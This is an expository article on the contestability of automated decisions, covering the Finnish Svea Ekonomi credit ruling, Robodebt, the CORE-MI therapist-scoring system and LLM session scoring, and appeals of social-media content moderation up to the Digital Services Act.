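# Contestability of Machine Learning Systems: Definitions, Designs and Their Use in Law

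## What it means to contest an automated decision

A decision system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions and have them changed. The idea is much older than computers. Courts hear appeals, government departments reconsider refusals, and ombudsmen take complaints. Contestability became a research topic of its own once lenders, employers, welfare agencies and online platforms began using software to make decisions about people. Much of this software is built with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data instead of having a person write them.

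In the European Union, contesting an automated decision is also a matter of law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the article allows such decisions, the person the system decides about, called the decision subject, may ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not define what contesting involves.

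### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. When he asked why, the company first replied that it didn't have to justify its decision, and then that it had relied on a score from an outside service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. He had no payment defaults on record, so the service had scored him on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, and nobody had looked at his income. Men received fewer points than women because men default more often, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers, so he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

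An explanation is information about how or why a system reached an output. The company's second answer was an explanation of a sort, though it mostly told him how scores work in general. The fact that a woman with his details would have got the loan explains the decision much more precisely. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, meaning a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to change.

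Recourse is the ability to change one's own circumstances to get a better decision in the future. An applicant who learns that she needs a slightly higher income can try to earn it. The Finnish applicant had almost no recourse, since he could not change his age or his mother tongue, and it would make little sense to move to a city just to get a loan for building materials.

A person who seeks recourse takes the decision to be correct, while a person who contests it presumes that it may be wrong (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*). Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns the next decision, while contestation concerns the last one and is adversarial, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds its error. They also point out that recourse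 requires information about features a person can change, whereas contestation requires information about the features that make a decision illegitimate, which tend to be things like race, sex and age. The counterfactual about being a woman was therefore useless to the Finnish applicant as advice, but very useful as evidence for contesting the decision.

An appeal, finally, is one of several forms of contestation: a request that someone review a decision and possibly reverse it. The applicant went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the company to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. By then the dispute was about the scoring method rather than just one man's loan. The tribunal found multiple discrimination, forbade the company to continue the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.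 In a summary by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman describes this as the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending.

A separate complaint against the same lender was about explanation. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, records an order that the company tell the complainant what logic its automated decisions followed and what role that logic played in the credit decision. The complainant had to bring a challenge to get an explanation, which people usually think of as something one needs before challenging a decision.

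### Six steps of an idealised challenge

In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) treats contestation as an argument between a person and an AI system and breaks an idealised version of it into six steps. In his example, a bank's system declines a loan because the applicant's debts are too high relative to her income.

1. Discovering the harm. The system produces a harmful decision and the person learns of it. A loan applicant knows at once that she has no loan, but she may not know that anything was wrong with the decision. The Finnish applicant knew of his refusal before he knew that his sex had counted against him.
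2. Explanation. She may ask why. The answer is that her debt-to-income ratio lies above the bank's threshold.
3. Deciding whether to challenge. She weighs that answer against whatever else she can find, such as documentation of the system or the results of an audit.
4. The challenger's argument. She can dispute the facts, for instance because the bank has recorded her debts wrongly. Or she can dispute the norm, by arguing that a principle of fair lending should override a policy that looks only at one threshold.
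5. The counter-argument. The reply takes the form of a justification: lending above the threshold would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy, which also protects her from debt she cannot afford.
6. Resolution. Someone adjudicates, and either the decision stands or something changes, in the decision or in the system.

Steps 2 and 5 are easy to confuse. An explanation describes how the output came about, while a justification gives reasons, drawn from law, policy or ethics, why it is acceptable. An explanation can be accurate even when the justification fails, which is roughly what happened in Finland. Nobody disputed how the score worked, but the company's economic defence of it did not satisfy the tribunal.

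Diakopoulos acknowledges that real disputes are messier than his model, which assumes a challenger with enough power to expect an answer. That power has to come from somewhere, such as a court, a legislature or the press. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 actual challenges through news reports, official statements and court documents. The institutions being challenged denied responsibility, played down the harm, tried to restrict who could challenge them, praised the algorithm, invoked secrecy, or made small concessions and stalled.

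One of these cases concerned a formula that the state of Idaho used to set budgets under Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. The state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest cuts to their support. This argument succeeded, and in 2017 they secured a court-mandated replacement for the formula. The state had still not fully put the replacement in place fourteen years into the dispute. Pi and colleagues worked from public sources, so their sample over-represents disputes that attracted attention, and it can't show how many people gave up at step 3.

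Most research has focused on step 2. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways challenges fail, treats explanation as one requirement among several. The person also needs evidence to check the explanation against, a forum that will hear the case, clear standards for judging it and a remedy. If any of these is missing, the challenge fails, however good the explanation was.

### An appeal, or a property of the system?

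All six steps come after the decision. Whether contestability itself begins only there is the main dispute over the word.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, distinguish two ideas with confusingly similar names. They use "designing for contestation" to mean giving decision subjects the means to appeal. Their example is the Houston teachers, some of whom lost their contracts over scores from a statistical system. The teachers won in court because the system's maker kept its method secret, which left them without enough information to challenge the scores. "Designing for contestability" means building a system that expert users can explore and correct as they work, as in a 2017 proposal for software that scores psychotherapists. Lyons and her colleagues doubt that decision subjects should always interact with the system directly. Those subjects may instead need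 a clear statement of reasons and a competent reviewer.

In 2019, the legal scholar Marco Almada extended the design idea to decision subjects under the name "contestability by design". He argued that the people a system will affect should be able to dispute its assumptions while its makers are still choosing them, for example by taking part in the design process. This is meant to prevent bad decisions, whereas an appeal can only repair them. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), an overview of the literature, sorts the field into work on challenges after the decision, challenges before it, and combinations of the two. Definitions of contestability also vary in breadth. Huang and Grote give one of the narrowest, defining it as the provision of information on which a decision subject can base a demand to revoke the decision.

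The choice of definition determines who can object. If a bank clerk can inspect a credit score, see what produced it and overrule it, but the applicant cannot request a review, the system is fairly contestable on the design reading and not contestable at all on the appeal reading.

The same overview takes a legal distinction between rules and standards from Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban. A legislature can write a contestation rule that fixes deadlines, notice requirements and forms in advance, or a standard that declares a right to contest and leaves the procedure to whoever applies it. Article 22 of the GDPR looks like a standard. That lets companies fit the procedure to their business, but it also lets them make the procedure useless.

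### What Australians took the word to mean

A public consultation provides some evidence of how people outside the research field understand contestability. In April 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on a draft ethics framework for AI with eight voluntary principles. Under the seventh, contestability, people affected by an algorithm must have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) believed this was the first such framework to make contestability a separate principle.

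The government received more than 130 written submissions and published 116. Lyons read the published ones, found 65 that used words such as "contest", "appeal", "redress" or "compensation", and sorted the relevant passages into themes. The writers included Microsoft, the National Australia Bank, the Law Council of Australia, universities, community groups and private individuals. Most submissions came from academia and business. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the welfare recipients and other vulnerable people whom such systems harm most were largely absent.

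Three themes emerged from the analysis of the submissions. Submitters disagreed about whether contestability is a democratic value in itself or a tool for securing fairness, accountability or autonomy. They broadly agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals against more powerful decision makers. Many added that a voluntary principle would protect nobody, and the Law Council held that proper contestability requires enforceability. The third theme was that contesting a machine's decision should resemble contesting a human one. Submitters proposed complaints desks, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts, and several insisted on review by a person.

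A majority of submissions therefore described contestability as something that happens after a decision, through an appeal or a similar process. Only a few discussed contestability within the system itself. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, wanted procedural protections designed into the software, and some health organisations considered how clinicians might dispute an output on the spot.

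The majority view deserves some caution because the government's paper had described "recourse mechanisms" as avenues for appeal, and most of the search terms used to select the 65 submissions refer to putting things right after the event. The writers may have focused on appeals because the government asked about them. Lyons and colleagues suggest that they may also have relied on procedures they already knew.

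They also doubt that appeals can achieve as much as the submissions suggest. Their example is the Australian scheme now known as Robodebt, which matched welfare records against tax returns, raised debts automatically and pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Recipients could appeal to an administrative tribunal, which overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the scheme continued. Many people never challenged their debt notices, and the government conceded that the system was unlawful only after a class action. An appeals process can even help a bad system avoid reform, because the operator can cite the process whenever someone proposes changes.

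The final principle, in the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), is wider than the draft. It covers effects on communities, groups and the environment, and it uses "AI system" where the draft had "algorithm", a change Microsoft had asked for. It is also weaker, because it applies only to significant effects and uses "should" where the draft had "must". The National Artificial Intelligence Centre has since developed the principles in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which tells organisations to create "contestability channels" whose strength matches the seriousness of the impact, and to make sure they can put things right. This is also guidance, so the Law Council's objection still applies.

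### Three research fields and five questions

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers in three fields of computing began studying contestability, and each field focused on a different kind of decision. Early work in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use and understand computer systems, concerned software that assesses professionals who also use it. Social computing researchers, who study how people deal with one another through technology, looked at platforms that remove users' posts or suspend their accounts. In natural language processing, which builds programs that handle human language, the decisions were judgements about text, such as whether a comment is abusive or a claim is true.

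Five questions make it possible to compare the situations of people who may want different things, such as a therapist, a suspended account holder and a reader who doubts a fact-check. The first is who brings the challenge, which might be the decision subject, a professional who uses the system, or someone acting for a group. The second is what they contest, which might be a single output, the data behind it, the rule, or the use of the system at all. The third is what information they have. The fourth is who hears the challenge and whether that person or body can change anything. The fifth is what effect a successful challenge has on the decision and on the system, since it can change the decision without changing the system. Robodebt's tribunal cancelled individual debts and left the system running, while the Finnish tribunal's order stopped a scoring practice that would have affected other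 applicants.

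## Software that scores psychotherapists

*Designing Contestability* (2017), by Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, introduced contestability to human-computer interaction as a design principle. It described CORE-MI (Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing), software that grades therapists, and considered how therapists might challenge it. Therapists are both the system's users and its decision subjects, so a therapist who disagrees with CORE-MI is defending her own work, unlike a bank clerk who overrules the credit score on somebody else's loan.

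The paper proposed built-in contestation, which lets users challenge the system from within and influence how it decides. This is the design sense of contestability. Other researchers later extended the idea to lawyers who use software to sort evidence.

### From recording to report card

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling, common in addiction treatment, that helps clients work through mixed feelings about changing their behaviour. Therapists ask open questions, reflect back what clients have told them and avoid lecturing. They tend to lose these skills without regular feedback, but most sessions are never rated because rating takes so much time. A human rater needs about three months of training and may then spend two hours on a 20-minute session, according to *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and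 colleagues, 2021), which describes a later version of the scoring system.

The software works on an audio recording that both therapist and client have agreed to. It finds the stretches of speech, groups them by voice and converts them to text. To work out which speaker is the therapist, it compares each speaker's words with two statistical models, one built from therapists' speech and one from clients', and gives each speaker the role whose model predicts the words better. It then divides the text into utterances, each roughly one thought, and labels what the therapist was doing in each.

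The labels come from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, a research manual. If a client says that a court sent him, the therapist's reply "That's why you're here" is a simple reflection, while "This wasn't your choice to be here" is a complex one because it goes beyond his words. Other labels cover open and closed questions, advice with or without permission, confrontation and warnings. Separate ratings, from 1 to 5, score the whole session on qualities including empathy and collaboration.

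CORE-MI's models learned to assign such labels from sessions that human experts had already coded. David Atkins, one of the developers, reported in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research* (2018) that they had 1,825 sessions, 356 of them coded in detail. The coded sessions contained about 300,000 statements, according to Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018).

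The therapist receives a report card on a website, with the transcript and the recording. *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* lists the report card's six measures: empathy, the general "spirit" of motivational interviewing, the ratio of reflections to questions, and the percentages of open questions, complex reflections and behaviour that fits the method.

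Some of these measures are much less reliable than others, partly because human raters disagree about them. Flemotomos and colleagues had two or three people code the same 14 sessions and calculated their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.95 for the number of open questions in a session, but 0.48 for complex reflections, 0.27 for simple ones and 0.12 for affirmations. The percentage of complex reflections therefore depends on a distinction that trained people do not draw reliably, and if a therapist disputes it, a second human rater might have disagreed with it too. Agreement on empathy was 0.53, although the raters never differed by more than one point on the five-point scale.

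### Correcting a transcript and disputing a score

Therapists objected to the idea that a machine would judge them and that they could not question it. A therapist can ask a human supervisor to explain a low mark, tell her something she didn't know about the client, and perhaps change her mind. A therapist can't do any of this with a number on a report card unless somebody has designed a way to.

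A score from a person or a program can also affect a therapist's livelihood. The Center for Practice Transformation's *Comparing Human and Artificial Intelligence Coding of Motivational Interviewing Skills* (2025) explains that trainees in Minnesota who scored at least 2 out of 4 on a scale of counselling skill were certified to claim payment for motivational interviewing services.

Software that learns from users' corrections was not new in 2017, and it handles some errors well. If the transcript has "you can't quit" where the therapist said "you can quit", anyone can play the recording and hear which is right. Nobody gains from keeping the mistake, and the developers can use the correction to improve the model.

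If a therapist disputes a low empathy score that a supervisor or an insurer has seen, playing the recording won't settle the dispute, because the two sides can hear the same words and still disagree about how empathetic they were. The therapist has an interest in a higher score, so the developers can't simply accept her correction as training data, or therapists would end up grading themselves. The insurer may have an interest in a lower score. She needs a way to put her disagreement and her reasons on record, and someone with the authority to weigh them.

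### The therapist and the drunk patient

The 2017 paper gives the example of a therapist whose score drops because she adapts to a patient who is drunk. The score might drop because she stops trying to draw out his reasons for change and instead asks short factual questions, such as how much he has had to drink and whether he drove. She might then tell him firmly not to drive home.

Suppose a therapist asks 20 open questions and 10 closed ones in a normal session, so 67 percent are open. With a drunk patient, she asks 5 open questions and 20 closed ones, and the figure falls to 20 percent. Her instruction about driving counts as directing the patient, which lowers the percentage of her behaviour that fits the method.

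The software may have transcribed the words correctly, labelled them as the manual requires and done the arithmetic right. If so, the therapist can't dispute the facts, but Diakopoulos also allows a challenger to dispute the norm. She can argue that the score measures adherence to a method, and that following the method would have been bad therapy that day.

I think this is the best argument in the paper, because a more accurate model would give her exactly the same low score.

 

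A better explanation would not help her much either, since she already knows that she asked a lot of closed questions. The record omits the patient's condition, and unless she can add it, whoever reads the score later will not know about it.

### Four strategies

The 2017 paper proposes four ways to make a system like CORE-MI contestable, including accuracy. It recommends that developers release the system in phases, starting with expert users who can recognise and report a wrong score, before it reaches people who might simply believe it. By 2018 a university training clinic and a network of opioid treatment facilities were using the technology. The system took in 5,097 recordings at a university counselling centre between September 2017 and March 2020. Flemotomos and colleagues had people transcribe and code 188 of these sessions, and kept the 92 from the later round out of training to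 check whether the system still worked well over time.

Legibility is the degree to which users can make sense of a system's behaviour, whether or not they can see its inner workings. The paper suggests showing how confident the system is in each score, letting users trace a score to the lines of transcript behind it, and letting them try different inputs. A therapist could, for example, reword a closed question as an open one and see how the percentage changes, in effect producing her own counterfactual explanation.

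The later system has some of this. Its developers chose a chain of separate steps over predicting scores directly from sound, partly so that therapists could see how each utterance was labeled. Tracing works well for the percentage of questions that are open, because the therapist can go through the questions one by one. It works less well for empathy, which is rated over the whole session. As for confidence, the system withholds the report and shows an error message if a recording fails basic quality checks, for example if it is shorter than a minute or contains too little speech. Users can attach comments to particular utterances, but Flemotomos and colleagues present these as an aid to self-assessment and supervision, not as a way to change a score.

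The paper also calls for training supervisors as well as therapists, because legible scores are of little use to people who don't know what they mean. A supervisor who knows that a therapist can have a good reason for a low percentage of open questions will ask about the session before drawing conclusions. This is in some tension with the aim of a later grant for CORE-MI, which was to "break the reliance on human judgment" in giving feedback, according to the grant database Grantome. If supervisors stop rating sessions themselves, fewer of them will be able to tell whether a disputed score is wrong.

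The remaining strategy is to keep monitoring the system for misuse and aggregate bias. If speech recognition made more mistakes with a certain accent, therapists with that accent might get slightly worse scores. Each therapist would see only her own scores, so someone has to compare scores across groups to detect the bias.

*Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions through highly contextualized language* (Flemotomos, Martinez et al., 2021) describes a program that judges whether therapists delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) competently. CBT tries to change the patterns of thought behind a patient's problems. The program's predictions improved when it received the clinic, the intensity of care, the type of client and the timing of the therapist's training as well as the transcript. Two therapists could therefore use identical words and get different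 results because they work at different clinics, and neither could discover this by reading her own transcript.

### What the pilot tested

The main evidence about how therapists react to CORE-MI is a pilot with ten novice and eleven experienced therapists. Each held a ten-minute session with a standardised patient (someone playing a client) and then received an automated report. *Design feasibility of an automated, machine-learning based feedback system for motivational interviewing* (2019) reports that all 21 found the system easy to use and were satisfied with their feedback. Eighty-three percent said the feedback matched their own view of their performance, and 90 percent said they were likely to use it in practice.

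Responses in interviews were less uniform. Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, also interviewed ten novices and eleven experienced counsellors after a mock session, so these were probably the same people, not an independent sample. The novices seemed willing to accept the evaluation because it looked objective, while the experienced counsellors were more likely to question results that did not match their own impressions. Some participants struggled to understand the measures. All 21 thought the tool could support feedback and supervision, but four worried that employers might misuse it.

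The study takes its title from a therapist's remark. Northeastern University reports the remark as a sign of trust in the technology, but it could equally be a reason for concern. Novices depend most on feedback and have the least experience to judge it by, so they may never challenge it even if they can. Hirsch encouraged therapists to voice disagreement and warned that the system was not infallible, although it was about 90 percent accurate compared with a human expert.

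The 2017 paper proposed four strategies but did not evaluate any contestation feature. Its pilot measured whether therapists liked the reports, not whether they could get a wrong score changed. The sessions were mock sessions, with no job or payment at stake. Three of the paper's authors held equity in a company building such tools. A later disclosure in Flemotomos and colleagues named four of the paper's authors, including Hirsch, as co-founders of Lyssn, which sells automated session scoring. These financial interests don't make the design principle wrong, but they are a good reason to want tests by people with no stake in the product.

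### Scoring with large language models

Researchers now use large language models to score therapy sessions. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on transcripts of real CBT sessions with people who had serious mental illness. Two experts had rated 30 of the sessions on 60 items each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' preferred configuration agreed with the experts at 0.46, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.71. The researchers chose fairly small models that can run on local machines and keep patients' words private. Stronger models may well do better.

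The preferred model was more accurate when it collected and assessed the relevant passages before giving a score. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to items the therapist met and items she missed, was 0.72 with this method and 0.67 when it gave a score first and then justified it. The collected passages also help a therapist who wants to object to her score, because she can point to a passage the model overlooked.

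Pillai and colleagues also had a second model act as a clinical supervisor and criticise the first model's ratings. Balanced accuracy then fell to 0.65, although the criticism slightly helped a larger model that scored all 60 items at once. An automated reviewer is therefore not a dependable replacement for a human one.

Their rating scale leaves room for good reasons to depart from the method, which could help the therapist with the drunk patient. A human rater can mark an item as appropriately omitted, and the therapist then gets the same credit as if she had done it. However, the model only classifies whether the therapist acted appropriately, using the transcript alone, so it could miss a reason that nobody mentioned aloud.

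In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026), the scoring model's agreement with the consensus of human raters was much higher, at 0.96 for motivational interviewing and 0.93 for CBT. But the sessions were synthetic, with one language model playing the patient and another playing a novice, intermediate or expert therapist. These deliberately distinct performances are easier to tell apart than those of real trainees, and the study used a different measure of agreement, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.46 from real sessions.

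Other tools assess chatbots that act as therapists. The language-model judge in *TherapyGym* (2026) gives skill scores that correlate at 0.56 with those of experts. *CounselReflect* (2026), a toolkit for auditing counselling conversations, lets users add their own measures to a library of 69. A clinic could add one for sessions with intoxicated clients and so challenge the scoring standard itself, but a therapist would still need her employer or insurer to accept the new measure.

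Therapists now have more information they can use to dispute a score than CORE-MI's first users had, but the published systems still give them no clear procedure for doing so. In *Predicting MI fidelity like a human*, the company Lyssn pledges to tell users which of its measures perform better than others. That would help a therapist argue that a particular score is unreliable, but it doesn't oblige anyone to consider her argument. Pillai and colleagues go further and insist on human review before anyone uses their scores for certification or performance reviews. They don't describe how a therapist would request that review or whether she could take part in it.

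## Appeals against content moderation on social media

Content moderation is the removal, restriction or labelling of users' posts and accounts by an online platform. Software flags some posts and users report others. Employees or contractors then review many of these posts, although during the COVID-19 pandemic some platforms left nearly all the reviewing to software.

Social media users subject to moderation are in a weaker position than CORE-MI's therapists. A therapist knows what an open question is and has a supervisor who can listen to the recording. A user may not know which rule she is supposed to have broken when Instagram disables her account, and nobody at the company knows her. But she can usually press a button to request a review, which the therapists could not do.

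Hirsch, the first author of the CORE-MI paper, joined the turn towards ordinary users in 2019, when he and several social media researchers proposed a workshop on contestability at a social computing conference. Their proposal, *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (Kluttz, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019), gave three reasons to let people contest automated decisions. Contesting a decision can reveal the values built into a system, such as the view of obscenity behind a ban on nudity. It can help fit the system to its context, since users know things that designers don't, for instance that a word that sounds like an insult is a greeting among friends. It can also make the system more legitimate in the eyes of the people it makes decisions about.

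They also expected two conflicts. Companies want to protect their methods as intellectual property, and information that helps an honest user challenge a decision can help other people game the system. If a platform told users exactly why its filter marked a post as spam, a small business could reword its advertisement, but spammers could use the same information to get past the filter.

### An experiment in which appeals made no difference

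*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested the claim about legitimacy in a large online experiment. Participants considered a hypothetical case in which a platform had made a moderation decision against the user. Some could appeal through one of several designs, while a comparison group had no appeal. The researchers measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decision-making, and how much control they felt they had.

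None of the designs improved these perceptions compared with having no appeal.

The appeals that participants wrote help explain why. Many contested the decision itself, but others questioned whether the platform should moderate such content at all, objected to letting software decide, or complained that the system as a whole was inconsistent. Participants almost always asked for human review, meaning that someone with the authority and information to change the decision should look at it again. In Diakopoulos's terms, many of them were disputing the norm, which reviewing a single post doesn't address.

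An important limit of the experiment, as Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod*, is that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome, which was always bad for the user. The experiment therefore compared having no appeal with having a futile one. It can't show how people would feel about an appeal that might restore their post, and it wasn't designed to show which kind of appeal corrects the most mistakes. But it is evidence against the idea that people would feel fairly treated just because they could state their case.

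*Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, found that control settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. This makes it more surprising that dummy appeals did not satisfy people. One possible reason for the difference is that users can easily overlook a setting that doesn't work, but they know when an appeal has failed. Whatever the reason, users' satisfaction is a poor test of contestability if a platform can raise it with settings that do nothing.

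### One restored name and an unchanged rule

Facebook used to require people to go by the name on their credit card, driving licence or student ID. Its software for detecting violations systematically suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whom Facebook eventually allowed to use his own name again. He told the *Washington Post* that this did nothing for "all the others they discriminated against".

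Many users appealed, but the software went on as before. This can happen when reviewers handle each appeal separately. A reviewer who finds that Brown Eyes is a man's real name restores his account, but her task doesn't include asking why the software doubts such names, so the next person called Brown Eyes is no better off. The appeals were good evidence of a faulty rule, but only once somebody put them together. The community did this itself, through the press, and Facebook then changed its process.

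Other biases are harder to notice from a single case, because a user who loses her account can't see how often the platform disables other people's accounts. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research by Instagram staff, who found that the platform was 50 percent more likely to automatically disable the accounts of people of colour.

For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish contestability from appeals and call for contestation to be built into systems. Earlier work on contestability had mostly focused on experts, and they wanted to know how ordinary users would view it.

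### What 33 users designed

In June 2020 the researchers held nine two-hour workshops over Zoom with 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed in the past, with three workshops each for people of colour, LGBTQ+ users and artists. About two thirds of the participants had experienced moderation themselves or heard about a friend's experience.

Each session started from a case in the news. Facebook had deleted a post by Francie Latour within 20 minutes because she quoted the racist abuse a man had directed at her young sons. Instagram had suspended the painter Betty Tompkins over a catalogue page showing one of her explicit works. Nyx Serafino, a gender-fluid sex worker, had found a community on Tumblr before the site changed its policy on adult content and its software began flagging posts aggressively. Latour could argue that Facebook had mistaken a report of abuse for abuse, but Serafino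 objected to the policy itself, and enforcing it with a perfectly accurate filter would have made things worse for her.

Participants first gave the platform school grades on qualities they chose themselves. Twenty of the 33 chose a quality related to inclusiveness, and nearly as many chose competence. They then listed the advantages and drawbacks of four ways to appeal: the usual "request review" button, a structured form showing what information the platform takes into account, a community forum, and a professional agent who argues on the user's behalf. After that, they designed a magical mug to help the person in the story, and finally a system of any kind that would let people like her influence moderation.

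Many of the designs gave users representation. Some participants wanted juries of randomly chosen users or votes on the rules, while others preferred an elected board or vetted volunteers. Their main argument was that someone from the community concerned can tell a slur from a word that its members have reclaimed, which moderators elsewhere often can't. One participant also thought that people would listen to friends who told them off, but would blame the algorithm for a deletion.

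The groups found serious problems with their own idea. A majority can outvote the minority that the system was meant to protect. Participants disagreed about whether someone without the relevant experience could judge, and one man in his late forties said he couldn't speak for a 22-year-old who was also Black. Jury service would be a lot of work, and it would expose ordinary users to material that has traumatised professional moderators. Vaccaro and colleagues add that if communities have different rules, users will find moderation even more inconsistent than they do now, and it will be harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

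Other designs concerned communication. Participants wanted help with making their case, because many people don't know which arguments a platform will consider, and they wanted access to a person by telephone or video call. But some thought moderators were the wrong people to talk to, since they only follow guidelines. A challenge to a rule has to reach somebody who can change it, and one participant's fanciful design tried to ensure this. A mug turned users' worries into vapour, which collected in the mugs at Instagram's next board meeting so that the board would have to discuss them.

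The most common theme was compassion, which surprised the researchers. People often lose a post just after something bad has happened to them, as Latour did, and the deletion cuts them off from friends who might have comforted them. Participants asked for moderators who acknowledge the harm, links to mental health support, and contact with family or community. They also understood that platforms might not provide any of this, because compassion costs money, and so does employing enough human moderators to answer every call.

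The workshops had few participants, all volunteers, so their results can't show what most users want, and nobody built or tested the designs. The workshops are useful mainly for showing how much more than a review button participants wanted. Their ideas included an apology and a sympathetic moderator, which would improve an appeal, and an elected board, which would change who makes the rules.

### Would users trust a jury?

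Shortly afterwards, in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested something close to the workshops' idea of representation. They showed American Facebook users a series of posts, each with a randomly chosen moderation decision, and varied who had supposedly made it: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Each participant saw decisions attributed to all four. Using questions from research on courts, they measured whether participants accepted the decision-maker's authority, for instance whether they thought it trustworthy and neutral.

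The researchers expected juries and expert panels to seem more legitimate than contractors and algorithms, because they are more independent of the company. Participants did see expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms, but also as more legitimate than juries. They valued expertise even when they had little idea what kind it was. In their comments, they tended to prefer groups to individuals as decision-makers, and some would accept an algorithm if people supervised it.

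This result is compatible with the workshop participants' views, because Pan and colleagues asked a general population about juries of Facebook users, whereas the participants wanted judges who knew a particular community. A Native American user might well prefer a jury of Native Americans to a panel of law professors, but still prefer the professors to a jury of random strangers.

More importantly, people considered the deciding body more legitimate when they agreed with its decision, and this agreement mattered more than anything about the process. This could explain the results of the 2020 experiment, in which every appeal failed. If the outcome matters most, a better appeal form shouldn't improve anyone's opinion of the platform when the appeal fails. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Pan and colleagues' participants judged first decisions rather than appeals, and the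 posts weren't their own.

It also makes it harder for contestability to build legitimacy. Whatever the decision on a divisive post, some users will dislike it, and a fair process will win over only some of them.

### Appeals with something at stake

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities and can permanently ban users from them, but Reddit requires moderators to let banned users appeal. Moderators issued more than 4.9 million permanent bans in 2021. If only one banned user in twenty appealed, volunteers would have about 250,000 appeals to read, many of them abusive.

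Atreja and colleagues worked with moderators to build AppealMod, a system that makes appealing slightly harder. A banned user must answer questions about what she did and whether she understands the community's norms before moderators see her appeal. The moderators then read her answers, can talk to her directly, and make the decision themselves.

The researchers tested AppealMod for four months in r/pics, a community of more than 29 million users, by randomly assigning appeals to the new process or Reddit's usual one. About 70 percent of the users who got the questions gave up, as did the writers of 91.3 percent of the toxic appeals. Moderators still granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups, which suggests that the questions did not drive away many people with good cases.

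However, a good case here means one that the moderators would have accepted. They told the researchers that they look for signs that a user has reflected on her behaviour and knows the rules. This makes a Reddit appeal partly a request for a second chance, which is closer to recourse than to contestation. It suits someone who broke a rule and regrets it better than someone banned by mistake, who has nothing to regret and may sound unrepentant when she says so. Her appeal also goes to the same team of volunteers that banned her. AppealMod gives users a structured form and a human to talk to, both of which the workshop participants asked for, but the experiment can't show whether a neutral reviewer would have restored more accounts.

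Users of Instagram and TikTok often cannot reach a human when they appeal a moderation decision. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2024) reports interviews with people in fields such as activism, sex work, sex education and LGBTQIA+ self-expression who had lost posts or accounts on the two platforms. They had tried to recover them through largely automated appeals, an arrangement the paper calls an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge", and found the process opaque and unjust. Transgender users and sex workers faced especially high barriers, and weaknesses in the process left room for discrimination, fraud and scams.

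Interviews with people who have lost their accounts show how different a real loss is from the hypothetical case in the 2020 experiment. These people were trying to recover their work and contacts, and how fair the form seemed mattered much less to them. The interviews can't show how often appeals go wrong.

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel of experts that reviews some of the company's decisions, has reached similar conclusions about procedure. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, the Board agreed that Meta had been right to disable an account. But it also said that people whose accounts are disabled should be able to give written reasons for their appeal, and that platforms should tell users whether and how they used AI to review content or impose a penalty.

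### The duties in the Digital Services Act

European Union law requires platforms to provide much of this. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, gives users three successive ways to contest a moderation decision. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, the DSA is much closer to a contestation rule than Article 22 of the GDPR is, because it fixes the procedure in advance.

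The platform must first send a statement of reasons when it restricts a user's content or account. Article 17 requires the statement to explain what the restriction is, which facts the platform relied on, which law or term of service the user broke and why, whether software was involved, and how the user can challenge the decision. Latour received a brief message that her post violated Facebook's standards. Today a European in her position would be entitled to know which standard her post violated and why.

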